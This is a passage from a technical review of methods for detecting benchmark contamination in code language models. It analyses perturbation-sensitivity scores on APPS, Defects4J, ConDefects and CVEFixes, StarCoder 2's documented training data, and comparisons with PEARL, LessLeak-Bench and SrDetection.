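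Shihab and colleagues show that the chance of detecting partial contamination depends on α × e × √m, where α is the share of items that the model was exposed to and m is the number of items. The remaining factor, e, is what they call the efficacy of the score. It is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest detectable share is approximately

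α = 2.486 / (e × √m)

PEARL's flag can be treated as a score of 1 or 0. With rates of 20% and 2%, its efficacy is 0.18 / √(0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.29. With 4% false positives it drops to 0.82. For three of the benchmarks in the study of code models, including QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs, the formula gives:

| Benchmark | Items | Smallest detectable share (2% false positives) | Smallest detectable share (4% false positives) |
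|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 31% | 48% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 15% | 24% |
| Defects4J | 854 | 7% | 10% |

The smallest detectable share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. If a model had memorized one in ten HumanEval problems, enough to change its position in a ranking, such an audit would probably not detect it.

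Even these figures are optimistic. They are valid only if the auditor knows the exact false-positive rate from unseen items of the same kind. The formula also relies on an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Shihab and colleagues tested it on nine pairs of models and text collections that had passed their checks, and the result was always too low, typically about 60% of the number of items needed. For QuixBugs, with 2% false positives and 31% of the programs memorized, an exact calculation gives a 59% chance of detection instead of the intended 80%.

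Shihab and colleagues also developed a way to calculate a 95% lower confidence bound on the share of exposed items. With 512 items, the bound was always zero. They estimate that showing a model had seen 10% to 20% of a benchmark would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group, more than most code benchmarks contain. A finding of "no evidence of contamination" is therefore uninformative unless the auditor also reports how much contamination the test could have detected.

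Small benchmarks cause a different problem for methods that create their own comparison texts. Zarzecki and colleagues tested a method that trains a language model to write "unseen" texts resembling the suspect ones. With 2,000 texts per set, the imitations were so easy to recognize that only 12 of 32 results were correct, fewer than the 16 expected from random guessing. When the model writing the imitations had trained on nearly all the available text, 23 were correct.

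The study of code models uses the full sensitivity scores rather than flags, which could make smaller differences detectable. On a benchmark as large as APPS, with 10,000 problems, an unfair comparison is a bigger obstacle than having too few items.

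## High scores: StarCoder on APPS, test generation and program repair

PEARL's error rates do not apply to paraphrases or renamed variables, so Djiré and colleagues had no measured scale for code models' scores and compared the scores with each other instead. They tested eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 benchmarks: six for code generation, six for vulnerability detection, two for summarization, three for program repair and three for test generation, with QuixBugs used for both repair and test generation.

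Most comparisons use the Mann-Whitney U test with the Bonferroni correction. With 48 comparisons (eight models on six benchmarks), the correction lowers a 5% significance threshold to about 0.1% for each.

A significant difference is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but on a large benchmark it can still be tiny. APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. If two models each have scores for all of them, the test finds a significant difference at the 1% level once one model has the higher score in 51.1% of all possible pairings of their scores. On QuixBugs, which has 40 programs, the threshold is about 67%.

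The differences that Djiré and colleagues report are much larger than that:

| Task | Change to the input | Sensitivity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Paraphrase | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4; StarCoder on APPS about 0.8 |
| Test generation | Renamed variables | Medians of 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Program repair (without Defects4J) | Renamed variables | 0.5 to 0.8; ConDefects has a median of about 0.7 |
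| Vulnerability detection (without CVEFixes) | Renamed variables | 0.4 to 0.8 |

In code generation, every model also had raised scores on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. Djiré and colleagues write that high values suggest "potential memorization or knowledge gaps". They take StarCoder's result on APPS as a sign of contamination, but attribute the high scores on MBPP, ConDefects and test generation mainly to the difficulty of the material. A score of 0.7 or 0.8 in the study can therefore indicate either explanation.

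### StarCoder's training data as a check

StarCoder allows a partial check because its developers, the BigCode project led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, documented its training data. Djiré and colleagues note that the data included both APPS and CodeContests, a set of competition problems, but APPS is the only code generation benchmark on which they single out StarCoder.

They call the model "StarCoder" in their results, but they cite the report on StarCoder 2 and name that version in an example. The version matters. For the first one, according to *StarCoder* (2023), the developers deleted code files that contained problem descriptions from APPS. They filtered the code for StarCoder 2 in a similar way, but left a gap. As Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, explain, they removed files with descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, and files with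 descriptions from APPS. However, they exempted a group of small mathematics and coding datasets called LHQ, which included:

- the 5,000 problems in the training half of APPS, with one solution each;
- CodeContests, with one solution per problem and programming language, or more than 13,000 examples. Lozhkov and colleagues do not specify whether these included the test problems.

Every size of StarCoder 2 trained on LHQ, and the 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions made about five passes over their training data. The data also included about four million accepted solutions to programming problems, along with their compiled forms, so StarCoder 2 may have trained on more solutions to CodeContests problems.

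If exposure reliably produced high scores, StarCoder should have stood out on both APPS and CodeContests. The table compares what the developers disclosed with the results:

| Benchmark | StarCoder 2's training data | StarCoder's score | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Training half included | About 0.8, well above other models | Yes, if the tested problems came from that half |
| CodeContests | Included | Not singled out | No |
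| HumanEval | Removed from code files | Not singled out | Yes |
| LBPP | Published after the model | Not singled out | Yes |
| MBPP | Removed from code files | Raised, as for every model | Unclear |

Counted by benchmark, this is one hit and one miss. Even the hit is weak evidence. Two of the six code generation benchmarks were known to be in the training data, so if StarCoder's one outlier had fallen on a benchmark at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of being one of those two.

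Whether StarCoder's score of 0.8 on APPS counts as a hit also depends on which problems Djiré and colleagues used. They describe APPS as a set of 10,000 problems, which includes both the training and test halves. If they used only the test half, as is usual, the score comes from problems that StarCoder's developers had tried to keep out of its training data. StarCoder could still have seen some solutions, because the filter looked for APPS problem descriptions and could miss a file that contained only a solution.

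If they tested both halves equally, the exposed half alone cannot explain the result. Suppose 0.8 is an average. If StarCoder scored 0.3 on the problems outside LHQ, about the same as other models, the exposed half would need to average 1.3, but the maximum is 1. The other half must then have averaged at least 0.6. If 0.8 is instead a median and the other half all scored below it, every exposed problem must have scored 0.8 or more.

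In PEARL's test on Pythia, ten passes over 1,000 texts pushed only about a fifth of them above a score of 0.2. The comparison is rough because StarCoder 2 is much larger than that version of Pythia and writing code from a description is a different task. Still, about five passes over half of a benchmark seem too few to produce such a high score.

WizardCoder's score on APPS provides no evidence about StarCoder's training data. Djiré and colleagues describe WizardCoder as a variant of StarCoder, but they used the version with 33 billion parameters, which its developers trained from DeepSeek-Coder, according to their model card.

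### Too large for an ordinary pass rate

StarCoder's score also seems too high given how rarely such models solve APPS problems. *MoTCoder* (2023), which compares methods for solving difficult programming problems, gives the original 15-billion-parameter StarCoder a pass rate of about 6.4% on the APPS test problems.

An item's largest fall cannot exceed the highest mean before a fall, or therefore the sum of the means at levels 0 to 4. If the model passes 6.4% of attempts at each of these levels, the average sensitivity score can be at most 5 × 0.064, or 0.32. Reaching that limit would require the model to solve different problems at every level. If StarCoder 2 solved twice as many problems, the limit would be 0.64, still below 0.8.

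So 0.8 is very unlikely to be an average fall in the ordinary pass rate on the test problems. The score may have been a more lenient measure, such as the share of tests a program passes or how closely it resembles a reference solution. Or StarCoder may have done far better on the problems used than on the usual test half. If those problems came from the training half, the high score on unperturbed inputs would be a more direct sign of memorization than the fall.

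The grade also affects how much the miss on CodeContests counts against the method. *MoTCoder* reports that an earlier WizardCoder, based on StarCoder, solved fewer than 1% of CodeContests problems. With pass-or-fail grades, the performance of a model that weak can hardly drop, so a low memorization score would not count against the method. But the same grades make 0.8 on APPS hard to explain unless StarCoder recited many solutions. A more lenient grade makes 0.8 possible, but it also lets performance drop further on CodeContests, so a low memorization score there would count against the method.

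Comparing StarCoder's scores on the two halves of APPS would be a much better test, because StarCoder's exposure to one half is documented and its developers tried to filter out the other. The halves may differ in difficulty, so an auditor should subtract the score difference between them for a model that trained on neither. If the original experiment covered both halves, this would require no new answers from StarCoder.

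### Knowledge gaps

A model can solve a problem and fail a variant of it without having memorized the original. Suppose it knows what a "substring" is but does not connect that word with "a run of consecutive characters". It solves a problem it has never seen that uses the first term, then fails a paraphrase that uses the second. Its score falls sharply because of this gap in its knowledge.

Such gaps could plausibly explain why every model had raised scores on MBPP. Djiré and colleagues suggest that its exercises require more specific knowledge. In one example, StarCoder 2 solved an MBPP exercise from the original wording and from a mild paraphrase, but its answer to a strong paraphrase crashed with a type error. The model may have failed to recall a memorized solution, or it may have misunderstood what kind of input the reworded exercise meant. MBPP also describes most tasks in a single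 sentence, so a paraphrase can easily change the only phrase that specifies what the program must do.

Exact copies are a less likely explanation because several developers tried to remove MBPP from their training data. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers the Alibaba model that Djiré and colleagues call QwenCoder, describes deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem. *Magicoder* (2023) describes searching its final-stage training data for MBPP descriptions and solutions. Together with checks for other benchmarks, this search removed only nine further examples. However, Magicoder's developers built it on CodeLlama and had no control over that model's training data.

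These filters miss reworded exercises, which Spiesberger and colleagues found in OLMo 3's training data for every MBPP problem. The models may therefore have trained on many reworded versions of the benchmark problems. But training on many wordings of a problem should make a model less sensitive to another wording, so it does not readily explain the high scores.

When all models are sensitive to changes in a benchmark, they may all have memorized it, or the benchmark may be fragile, meaning that small changes make its items harder for anyone. Testing the models on similar exercises written after their training, and altered in the same way, could separate the two explanations. If the models were equally sensitive to the new exercises, memorization of the old ones could not be the cause.

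### High scores with almost no known exposure

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed ConDefects, the repair benchmark with the highest scores, to avoid contamination. It contains 1,254 faulty Java programs and 1,625 faulty Python programs from the competition site AtCoder. All date from October 2021 to September 2023, after the original ChatGPT's training data ended. These dates don't rule out contamination in later models. StarCoder 2's code, for instance, came from an archive copy from September 2023.

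A search of real training data suggests that exposure was nevertheless rare, at least for one earlier model. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, looked for benchmark items in the code used to train the first StarCoder. A program flagged similar files, and at least two people then checked each match. Their counts bear little relation to the sensitivity scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Items found | Sensitivity scores across models |
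|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair | 40 of 40 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| ConDefects | Repair | 8 of about 2,860 | Median about 0.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Test generation | 0 of 1,140 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Devign | Vulnerability detection | 7 of about 2,730 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| VulnPatchPairs | Vulnerability detection | 0 of 100 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The training data contained a copy of the whole QuixBugs repository, but the models were at least as sensitive to ConDefects. These counts are for the first StarCoder, whose training code ended in 2022, so they do not rule out exposure in the eight tested models. BigCodeBench gives firmer evidence about StarCoder 2. It appeared in June 2024, four months after the report on that model, so StarCoder 2 cannot have trained on the finished benchmark. Yet StarCoder's scores were at the top of the range on all three test generation benchmarks.

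Djiré and colleagues attribute the high scores on ConDefects to bugs that span several functions or require an understanding of a whole module. This does not match how Wu and colleagues built the dataset, because they kept only programs with a single faulty statement, which the programmer had fixed by changing one line. A model may still need to read several functions to find that line in the Java files, which average 181 lines and 16 functions, but the Python files average only 41 lines and between two and three functions.

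The loss of variable names is not an obvious explanation either, because contest solutions typically use short names that hold little information. Noise may account for part of the result. As calculated earlier, a program that a model repairs half the time can score 0.51 on average even if renaming has no effect.

ConDefects would allow a cleaner test because it records the date and difficulty of each program. WizardCoder's base model, DeepSeek-Coder, was trained on GitHub code up to February 2023, according to Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues. An auditor could compare WizardCoder's scores on programs of similar difficulty from before and after that month. A median near 0.7 in both groups would be strong evidence against exposure as the main cause of the high scores.

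A model can get a high sensitivity score on vulnerability detection by guessing. Suppose it classifies functions as vulnerable or safe, and renaming variables changes its answer at random. It always gives the same answer to the same variant, so each of the six levels has a mean of 0 or 1. There are 64 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Only seven never change from right to wrong, because they are all wrong, all right, or wrong up to some level and right from then on. The other 57 have a sensitivity score of 1, so the expected score is 57/64, or 0.89.

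If the model instead guesses independently on every attempt, the expected score is 0.51. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, however inaccurate it is. Guessing could therefore produce the scores of 0.4 to 0.8 on the five benchmarks, if the grades are simply right or wrong. Publishing the accuracy at each level would show whether the models did better than guessing.

### Task and perturbation mixed together

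Djiré and colleagues found higher sensitivity in test generation than in code generation, with p < 0.001 on a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched measurements could be due to chance. They conclude that perturbation has a greater effect on tasks that require a deeper understanding of code. But they perturbed the two tasks differently, paraphrasing descriptions for code generation and renaming variables for test generation, and the t-test cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the perturbation.

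Test generation does not stand out when the perturbation is the same. Its range of 0.4 to 0.7 overlaps heavily with the ranges for repair and vulnerability detection in the first table, which also come from renaming. However, summarization scores stayed below 0.3 under renaming, so the task or the way it is graded must matter too.

QuixBugs comes closest to a controlled comparison, because models both repaired its programs and wrote tests for them, with variables renamed for both tasks. The programs and any exposure to their code were therefore the same, although a model might remember a published repair without remembering the tests. Comparing the two scores for each program would show how much the task affects them. To measure the effect of the perturbation, an auditor could have models write tests from both a description and the code, altering only the description in one run and only the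 names in another.

Djiré and colleagues also report correlations above 0.85 between the sensitivities of the three test generation benchmarks. They infer that the benchmarks measure the same basic ability, but a shared reaction to renaming would also produce high correlations. The estimates are also imprecise if each correlation comes from one score per model, because with eight models an observed 0.85 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.36 to 0.97.

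### Comparing models on one benchmark

Comparing several models on one benchmark avoids many of these problems because only the model changes. StarCoder's result on APPS is therefore better evidence of memorization than the high median on ConDefects, despite the doubts about the size of the APPS result.

Another advantage of the APPS result is that StarCoder scored higher on APPS than other models did, and higher than it did on other code generation benchmarks. Suppose that StarCoder scores 0.8 on APPS and 0.35 elsewhere, while the other models score 0.35 on APPS and 0.3 elsewhere. StarCoder's excess over the other models is then 0.45 on APPS and 0.05 elsewhere. Neither a generally fragile model nor a generally fragile benchmark can explain the 0.40 difference between these.

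That remainder may come from memory of particular problems, but StarCoder may also have learned the usual form of APPS problems from the 5,000 it trained on. It would then do better on any problem in that form, including unseen ones, and its score would drop more when a paraphrase changed the form. Exposure to the benchmark could have this effect even if StarCoder had memorized none of the problems.

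Models also differ in how far their performance can fall and in how noisy their scores are. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, may also matter, because Djiré and colleagues suggest that it makes models less sensitive. The StarCoder 2 models that Lozhkov and colleagues describe were not instruction-tuned.

Finally, the other models may have been trained on APPS too. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* names HumanEval and MBPP among the benchmarks its developers removed, but does not mention APPS there. QwenCoder still had some of the lowest scores in code generation. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on APPS. If it was, its low score would be another case where the method failed to detect training data; otherwise, it would be a suitable model to compare with StarCoder.

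## Low scores: Defects4J, CVEFixes and code summarization

Researchers have long suspected that code models trained on Defects4J and on CVEFixes, a collection of security patches paired with the vulnerable code they replaced. Djiré and colleagues nevertheless found low sensitivity scores on both, and on code summarization:

| Benchmark | Sensitivity scores | Scores on comparable benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
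| Defects4J (program repair) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 on QuixBugs and ConDefects |
| CVEFixes (vulnerability detection) | Below 0.1 for every model | 0.4 to 0.8 on the other five |
| Two summarization benchmarks | Medians below 0.3 | None for the same task |

The differences for Defects4J and CVEFixes are statistically significant. Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to repair the kinds of bugs in Defects4J and to recognize common vulnerability patterns, and that concerns about contamination of these benchmarks may be overstated. They attribute the summarization scores to the large amount of documented code in training data and to how standardized the task is.

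PEARL's test on Pythia showed that a low score is weak evidence against memorization, so this conclusion needs other evidence to support it. For Defects4J, there is direct evidence of memorization.

### How well models know Defects4J

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, examined the files that contain the published fixes, using an older version of Defects4J with 438 bugs. They used three measures:

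- **Membership** is whether a benchmark's repositories appear in The Stack, a public collection of source code on which StarCoder 2 and other models trained. For Defects4J, 80% of them do.
- **Negative log-likelihood** measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. An average of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per token, and an average of 0.85 to 43%.
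- **Five-gram accuracy** is how often a model that receives the preceding code produces exactly the next five tokens.

For comparison, they used GitBug-Java, a set of 199 bugs from 2023, and Java files from repositories created in 2024. Four of their nine models gave these results:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java files | Five-gram accuracy: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java files |
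|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

The older model codegen-multi has clearly memorized much of Defects4J. When Ramos and colleagues gave it the first 11 lines of one function from the Java library Lang, it reproduced the next 12 lines of the fixed version token for token, including the comments.

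The evidence for the other models is weaker. In Ramos and colleagues' full figures, Defects4J had the lowest negative log-likelihood for only five of the nine models, although they write that it was lowest for all of them. For the other four, including StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, another set of code was lower by 0.01 to 0.03. Defects4J was the lowest of the three Java sets for all nine models.

They also report that Llama 3.1 showed little sign of memorization, because GitBug-Java was only 1.27 times as surprising to the 70B model as Defects4J. The same ratio is 1.14 for StarCoder2 and 1.09 for CodeLlama, so these two show even less sign of it. They are also the models most closely related to those in the study by Djiré and colleagues, which did not include codegen-multi. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. However, The Stack contains between 39% and 61%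 of GitBug-Java's repositories, depending on the version, so the models may have memorized some of that code too. The gap between Defects4J and the new Java files is larger, although those files may also differ from it in style.

A repository's presence in the training data does not establish that the model saw a particular bug from it. Zhou and colleagues found only 2 of 483 Defects4J items (0.4%) when they searched the first StarCoder's training data. They found 0.7% of the items in a repair benchmark built from CVEFixes and a similar collection. These counts support the view that concerns about contamination are overstated, but the search could have missed many items. It flagged two texts only if they shared at least 70% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens. If an item was a single function that made up 5% of a training file, the overlap would be about 5%, and the search would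 not flag it.

### Familiarity and fragility

Ramos and colleagues measured how familiar a file is to a model, while Djiré and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs after a change to its input. A model can be familiar with a benchmark and still get a low sensitivity score in at least three ways:

- It may remember the project's code but not the fix. The faulty and fixed versions of a file usually differ by a few lines, so a model that trained only on the faulty version would find the fixed one familiar too.
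- It may remember the fix but be able to repair the bug without that memory.
- It may depend on its memory of the fix and still recall it after the variables get new names.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compares familiarity and fragility on the same bugs. The researchers rewrote faulty Java functions without changing their behavior, for example by replacing names with synonyms, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and swapping the two sides of comparisons. They then had seven models try to repair each original and rewritten function ten times, and ran the projects' tests on the results.

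After the rewriting, all seven models scored 4.0 to 16.0 percentage points lower on Defects4J bugs whose original version they had solved at least once. On GitBug-Java, none of the three commercial models tested had a statistically significant fall. Defects4J therefore looks more fragile than GitBug-Java, but more robust than ConDefects and QuixBugs. However, the three models had solved only 37, 17 and 15 GitBug-Java bugs, so the test could easily have missed a fall of four or five points.

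For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues also sorted the Defects4J bugs into five groups by familiarity, measured by negative log-likelihood. The most familiar group had the largest average fall in success rate in every model. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, the correlation between familiarity and the size of the fall was between 0.17 and 0.40, and for StarCoder2 it was not quite significant. This is some evidence for the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis in code, but familiar bugs may also be easier, and success rates on easy bugs have more room to fall. For three of the four models, the falls grew again among the least familiar bugs, which suggests that models are also fragile on very unfamiliar code.

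### Low clean scores

A model can also have a low sensitivity score because it rarely solves the original problem. To distinguish this explanation from the others, an auditor needs the clean score and a measure of performance loss that accounts for it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use such a measure in a study of language inference rather than code. In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

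R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on unaltered inputs, s_pert is the score on perturbed ones, and c is the score expected from guessing. If a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 80% to 65%, then R = 100 × (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 50. A model that falls from 60% to 55% also has an R of 50, although it lost a third as many points.

Guessing almost never repairs a bug, so c is close to zero for program repair. Applied to the Defects4J results of De Koning and colleagues, the formula changes the order of the models:

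| Model | Original success rate | After rewriting | Fall in points | Retained (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 73% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 | 54% |

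StarCoder2 and Gemma 2 lost about the same number of points, but that loss was more than half of StarCoder2's successes and less than a fifth of Gemma 2's.

The low values of R for weak models are partly an artefact of how the bugs were selected. De Koning and colleagues kept only bugs that a model had solved at least once in its ten attempts at the original. A model that solves a bug 5% of the time will sometimes succeed once in ten attempts, and that bug then enters the comparison with a success rate of 10%. On new attempts, the model would average 5% even if the code were not rewritten. Choosing the bugs with one set of attempts and measuring the clean score with another would remove this bias.

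StarCoder2 solved only 36 Defects4J bugs at least once, and succeeded in 13.9% of its attempts on those. The study must have included at least the 409 bugs that Claude solved, so StarCoder2's average success rate on clean inputs was at most about 1.2%. At that rate, a sensitivity score based on passing tests could average at most 0.06.

Djiré and colleagues report 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J. If that range includes StarCoder, either their version repaired far more bugs or they graded repairs more leniently, perhaps by resemblance to the published fix. The faulty function and the fix are nearly identical, so if grading was by resemblance and allowed for the new names, a model that returned the faulty function unchanged would score highly at every level and look robust without having repaired anything.

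The paper's charts show sensitivity scores but no clean scores. It reports that QwenCoder had no measurable results on some repair benchmarks, so at least one model may have been failing. The paper's scripts and results are public, and if they include the mean grade at each level, anyone could calculate R for all 19 benchmarks.

The low scores for summarization may also result from how summaries are graded. PEARL used ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, two models scored only 0.18 and 0.20 on this measure with the original names. If a model's summaries score about 0.2 at every level, no fall can be much larger than 0.2, and a median below 0.3 is almost guaranteed. Placeholder names lowered the scores in that experiment by about a fifth, which was only 0.03 or 0.04. That fall would look like robust generalization on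 the sensitivity scale, whereas an R of 80 shows a noticeable loss.

Like any ratio to the clean score, R is unreliable when the model hardly does better than chance on the original inputs. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) addressed this problem earlier by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of solved puzzles that it fails after a small change. This keeps a model that only guesses from appearing to have memorized a lot. But a model that solves 10% of the puzzles and then fails half of those scores only 0.05, so a low score can mean either that a model reasons well or that it solves very little.

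### Constant answers

A model that calls every function vulnerable has a sensitivity score of zero, even though it is wrong about all the patched ones. Such constant answers could explain why all eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes. It would be surprising if they had all learned its patterns that thoroughly but remained fragile on five other benchmarks that test the same skill. However, the models evidently did not give constant answers on those five, so something about CVEFixes would have to cause constant answers there, such as longer pieces of code or a different prompt. If most of the tested functions were vulnerable, a model that called them all vulnerable would also have a high clean score, so the problem would not show up in R.

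To check whether a model is giving a constant answer, an auditor could count how often it answers "vulnerable" at each perturbation level and calculate its accuracy separately for vulnerable and patched code. If accuracy is high for both and stays high after renaming, the model is not giving a constant answer.

A model can also start giving a constant answer only after a perturbation, which tends to raise its sensitivity score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from sentence pairs in MNLI, a language inference benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most frequent answer then covered 87% of the pairs, up from 52%. Many of its correct answers became wrong because it had shifted towards one answer, even where it could still tell the pairs apart.

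To correct for this, they calculated centred accuracy. A model scores each possible answer, and they subtracted that answer's average score over all items, then chose the answer with the highest result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 22% of its above-chance performance by ordinary accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. The calculation requires token probabilities, which the eight open code models provide.

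### Near-copies in the training data

Heavy duplication may make a model tolerant of noise, and Djiré and colleagues suggest that this tolerance could explain the low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes. The model's performance would then still fall suddenly, but only after a larger change to the input than they made.

The suggestion is plausible for popular Java projects. Each new release of a library repeats most of its code, and other developers copy that code into their own projects with slight edits. A model trained on these copies has learned to produce the same function from slightly different contexts. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes some memorization to such near-copies and finds that some repeated texts in the Pile have far more of them than others. An auditor who counts only exact copies could badly underestimate how often a model has seen an item.

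Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested a related idea, that models' scores drop less on perturbed items if the text was in their training data. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for passages from MNLI and from ANLI, a harder benchmark whose writers tried to fool models. They then used five perturbations to compare how much four open models' scores dropped on items with and without a match. Only seven of the 80 comparisons had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, and about four would do so by chance. The seven differences went in both directions, and the average difference over all 80 was −0.8 points.

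These results count against the idea that ordinary exposure makes a model robust, but they hardly test whether heavy duplication does. The matches were mostly source passages, such as Wikipedia text, and rarely the second sentence that the benchmark's writers had added. The comparison also did not separate passages with one copy from passages with hundreds. Two of the four models came from other developers, so a passage in OLMo 2's data may not have been in the training data for those two.

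A better test would use a code model with open training data. An auditor could count the near-copies of each Defects4J fix in that data, then increase the perturbation until performance falls. If near-copies cause the model's tolerance of perturbation, performance should withstand stronger perturbation on fixes with many near-copies than on equally difficult fixes with few. If the model has instead learned to repair such bugs, the number of near-copies should make little difference.

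### Renaming that leaves recall intact

Even when code is not heavily duplicated, renaming its variables may change too little to disrupt a model's recall. Renaming `searchList` and `replacementList` in the function that codegen-multi reproduced would leave the comments in place, including one about counting replacement text that is longer than the text it replaces. Contest programs, such as those in ConDefects, usually have fewer comments, which could partly explain the difference in scores between the two benchmarks.

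De Koning and colleagues found that renaming alone rarely reduced a model's success on Defects4J, though Gemma 2 27B was the exception. For Claude and GPT-4o, replacing a chain of `else if` conditions with nested conditions was the change most consistently associated with failure. Renaming reduced success more when combined with such structural changes.

However, they replaced names with natural synonyms, such as `result` for `total`. Djiré and colleagues used random names, which remove more information, so their renaming was probably a stronger change. The lack of an effect is also weak evidence about StarCoder2, which solved too few bugs for the analysis to detect one.

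An auditor could check this explanation by also changing the structure of the renamed code, both for Defects4J and for bugs too recent for the model to have seen. If repair success falls much more on Defects4J, renaming alone was too weak to reveal the model's dependence on memory. If it falls equally on both, the structural changes probably just make the code harder to repair.

### Generalization and shortcuts

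The remaining possibility is that the models do not depend on memory of these items. They may understand the code, as Djiré and colleagues propose, or they may rely on shortcuts, superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer. For instance, a model might call a C function vulnerable whenever it contains `strcpy`, a command known for causing memory errors. Renaming variables leaves `strcpy` unchanged, so the model would give the same answer without having memorized or understood the function.

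Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that shortcuts explain much of the robustness of models in language inference. With all nouns removed from the inputs, every model that answered without first reasoning in writing kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence often indicate a contradiction, and removing nouns leaves these words in place. ANLI contains fewer such cues.

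To rule out memorization, the researchers collected 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the second sentences for most of them, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models they tested retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested retained more on the other items. No model could have seen the items before, so memorizing them cannot explain the robustness.

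Removing every noun is a much harsher change than renaming variables, and only one volunteer checked most items, so the design carries over to code but the percentages do not. For vulnerability detection, an auditor could write new functions that use `strcpy` safely and others that are vulnerable without it. A model that relies on the shortcut would get both kinds wrong, and renaming the variables would still hardly change its answers.

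For Defects4J, the corresponding test would use bugs that the same Java projects fixed after a model's training data ended. If the model has learned to repair such bugs, its clean score and R should be about the same on old and new bugs of similar difficulty. A much lower clean score on the new bugs, with a similar R, would suggest that memorization helps the model with the old ones in a way that renaming does not disrupt. In the nearest existing comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved at least 48% of the Defects4J bugs and only 24% of the usable ones in GitBug-Java, but GitBug-Java comes from different projects and may be harder.

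## Whether other tests for exposure agree

If high sensitivity scores reflect training data, other methods should find signs of exposure in the same models and benchmarks. The closest comparison is *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which also tests an item against altered copies of itself. Li, Fan and colleagues applied their method to 15 models and to four benchmarks that Djiré and colleagues also used: APPS, HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench.

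### How SrDetection works

SrDetection decides for each item whether a model has probably trained on it:

1. A language model writes ten variants of the item's code, with new names for the functions, parameters and variables. The logic, layout and comments stay the same.
2. A language model also proposes new inputs for the example tests, and running the original code supplies the matching outputs.
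3. SrDetection measures how easy the original and each variant are for the model under examination.
4. It flags the item if the original is easier than all ten variants.

The new names are meaningful, unlike the random ones in the sensitivity study. For instance, `has_close_elements` becomes `has_elements_nearby`. The variants therefore keep most of the information that random names remove.

When token probabilities are available, the easiest version is the one with the lowest perplexity:

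perplexity = exp(negative log-likelihood)

Ramos and colleagues measured surprise on Defects4J with the negative log-likelihood. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In one example, a function that calculates the capacity a ship needs had a perplexity of 1.71, or a typical probability of 59% per token. Its ten variants had perplexities from 2.03 to 2.76, or 49% to 36% per token, so SrDetection flagged the function.

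When only the model's outputs are available, SrDetection gives the model the beginning of each version to continue. It then calculates the share of seven-token runs in the true continuation that also appear in the model's continuation. It flags the item if this share is higher for the original than for every variant.

Both forms of SrDetection measure familiarity rather than fragility, so they can flag an item that has a low sensitivity score without either method being wrong.

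### The test with planted problems

To check the method, Li and colleagues split a set of APPS problems in half. They continued training two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on one half mixed with five times as much web text, and held out the other half as unseen material.

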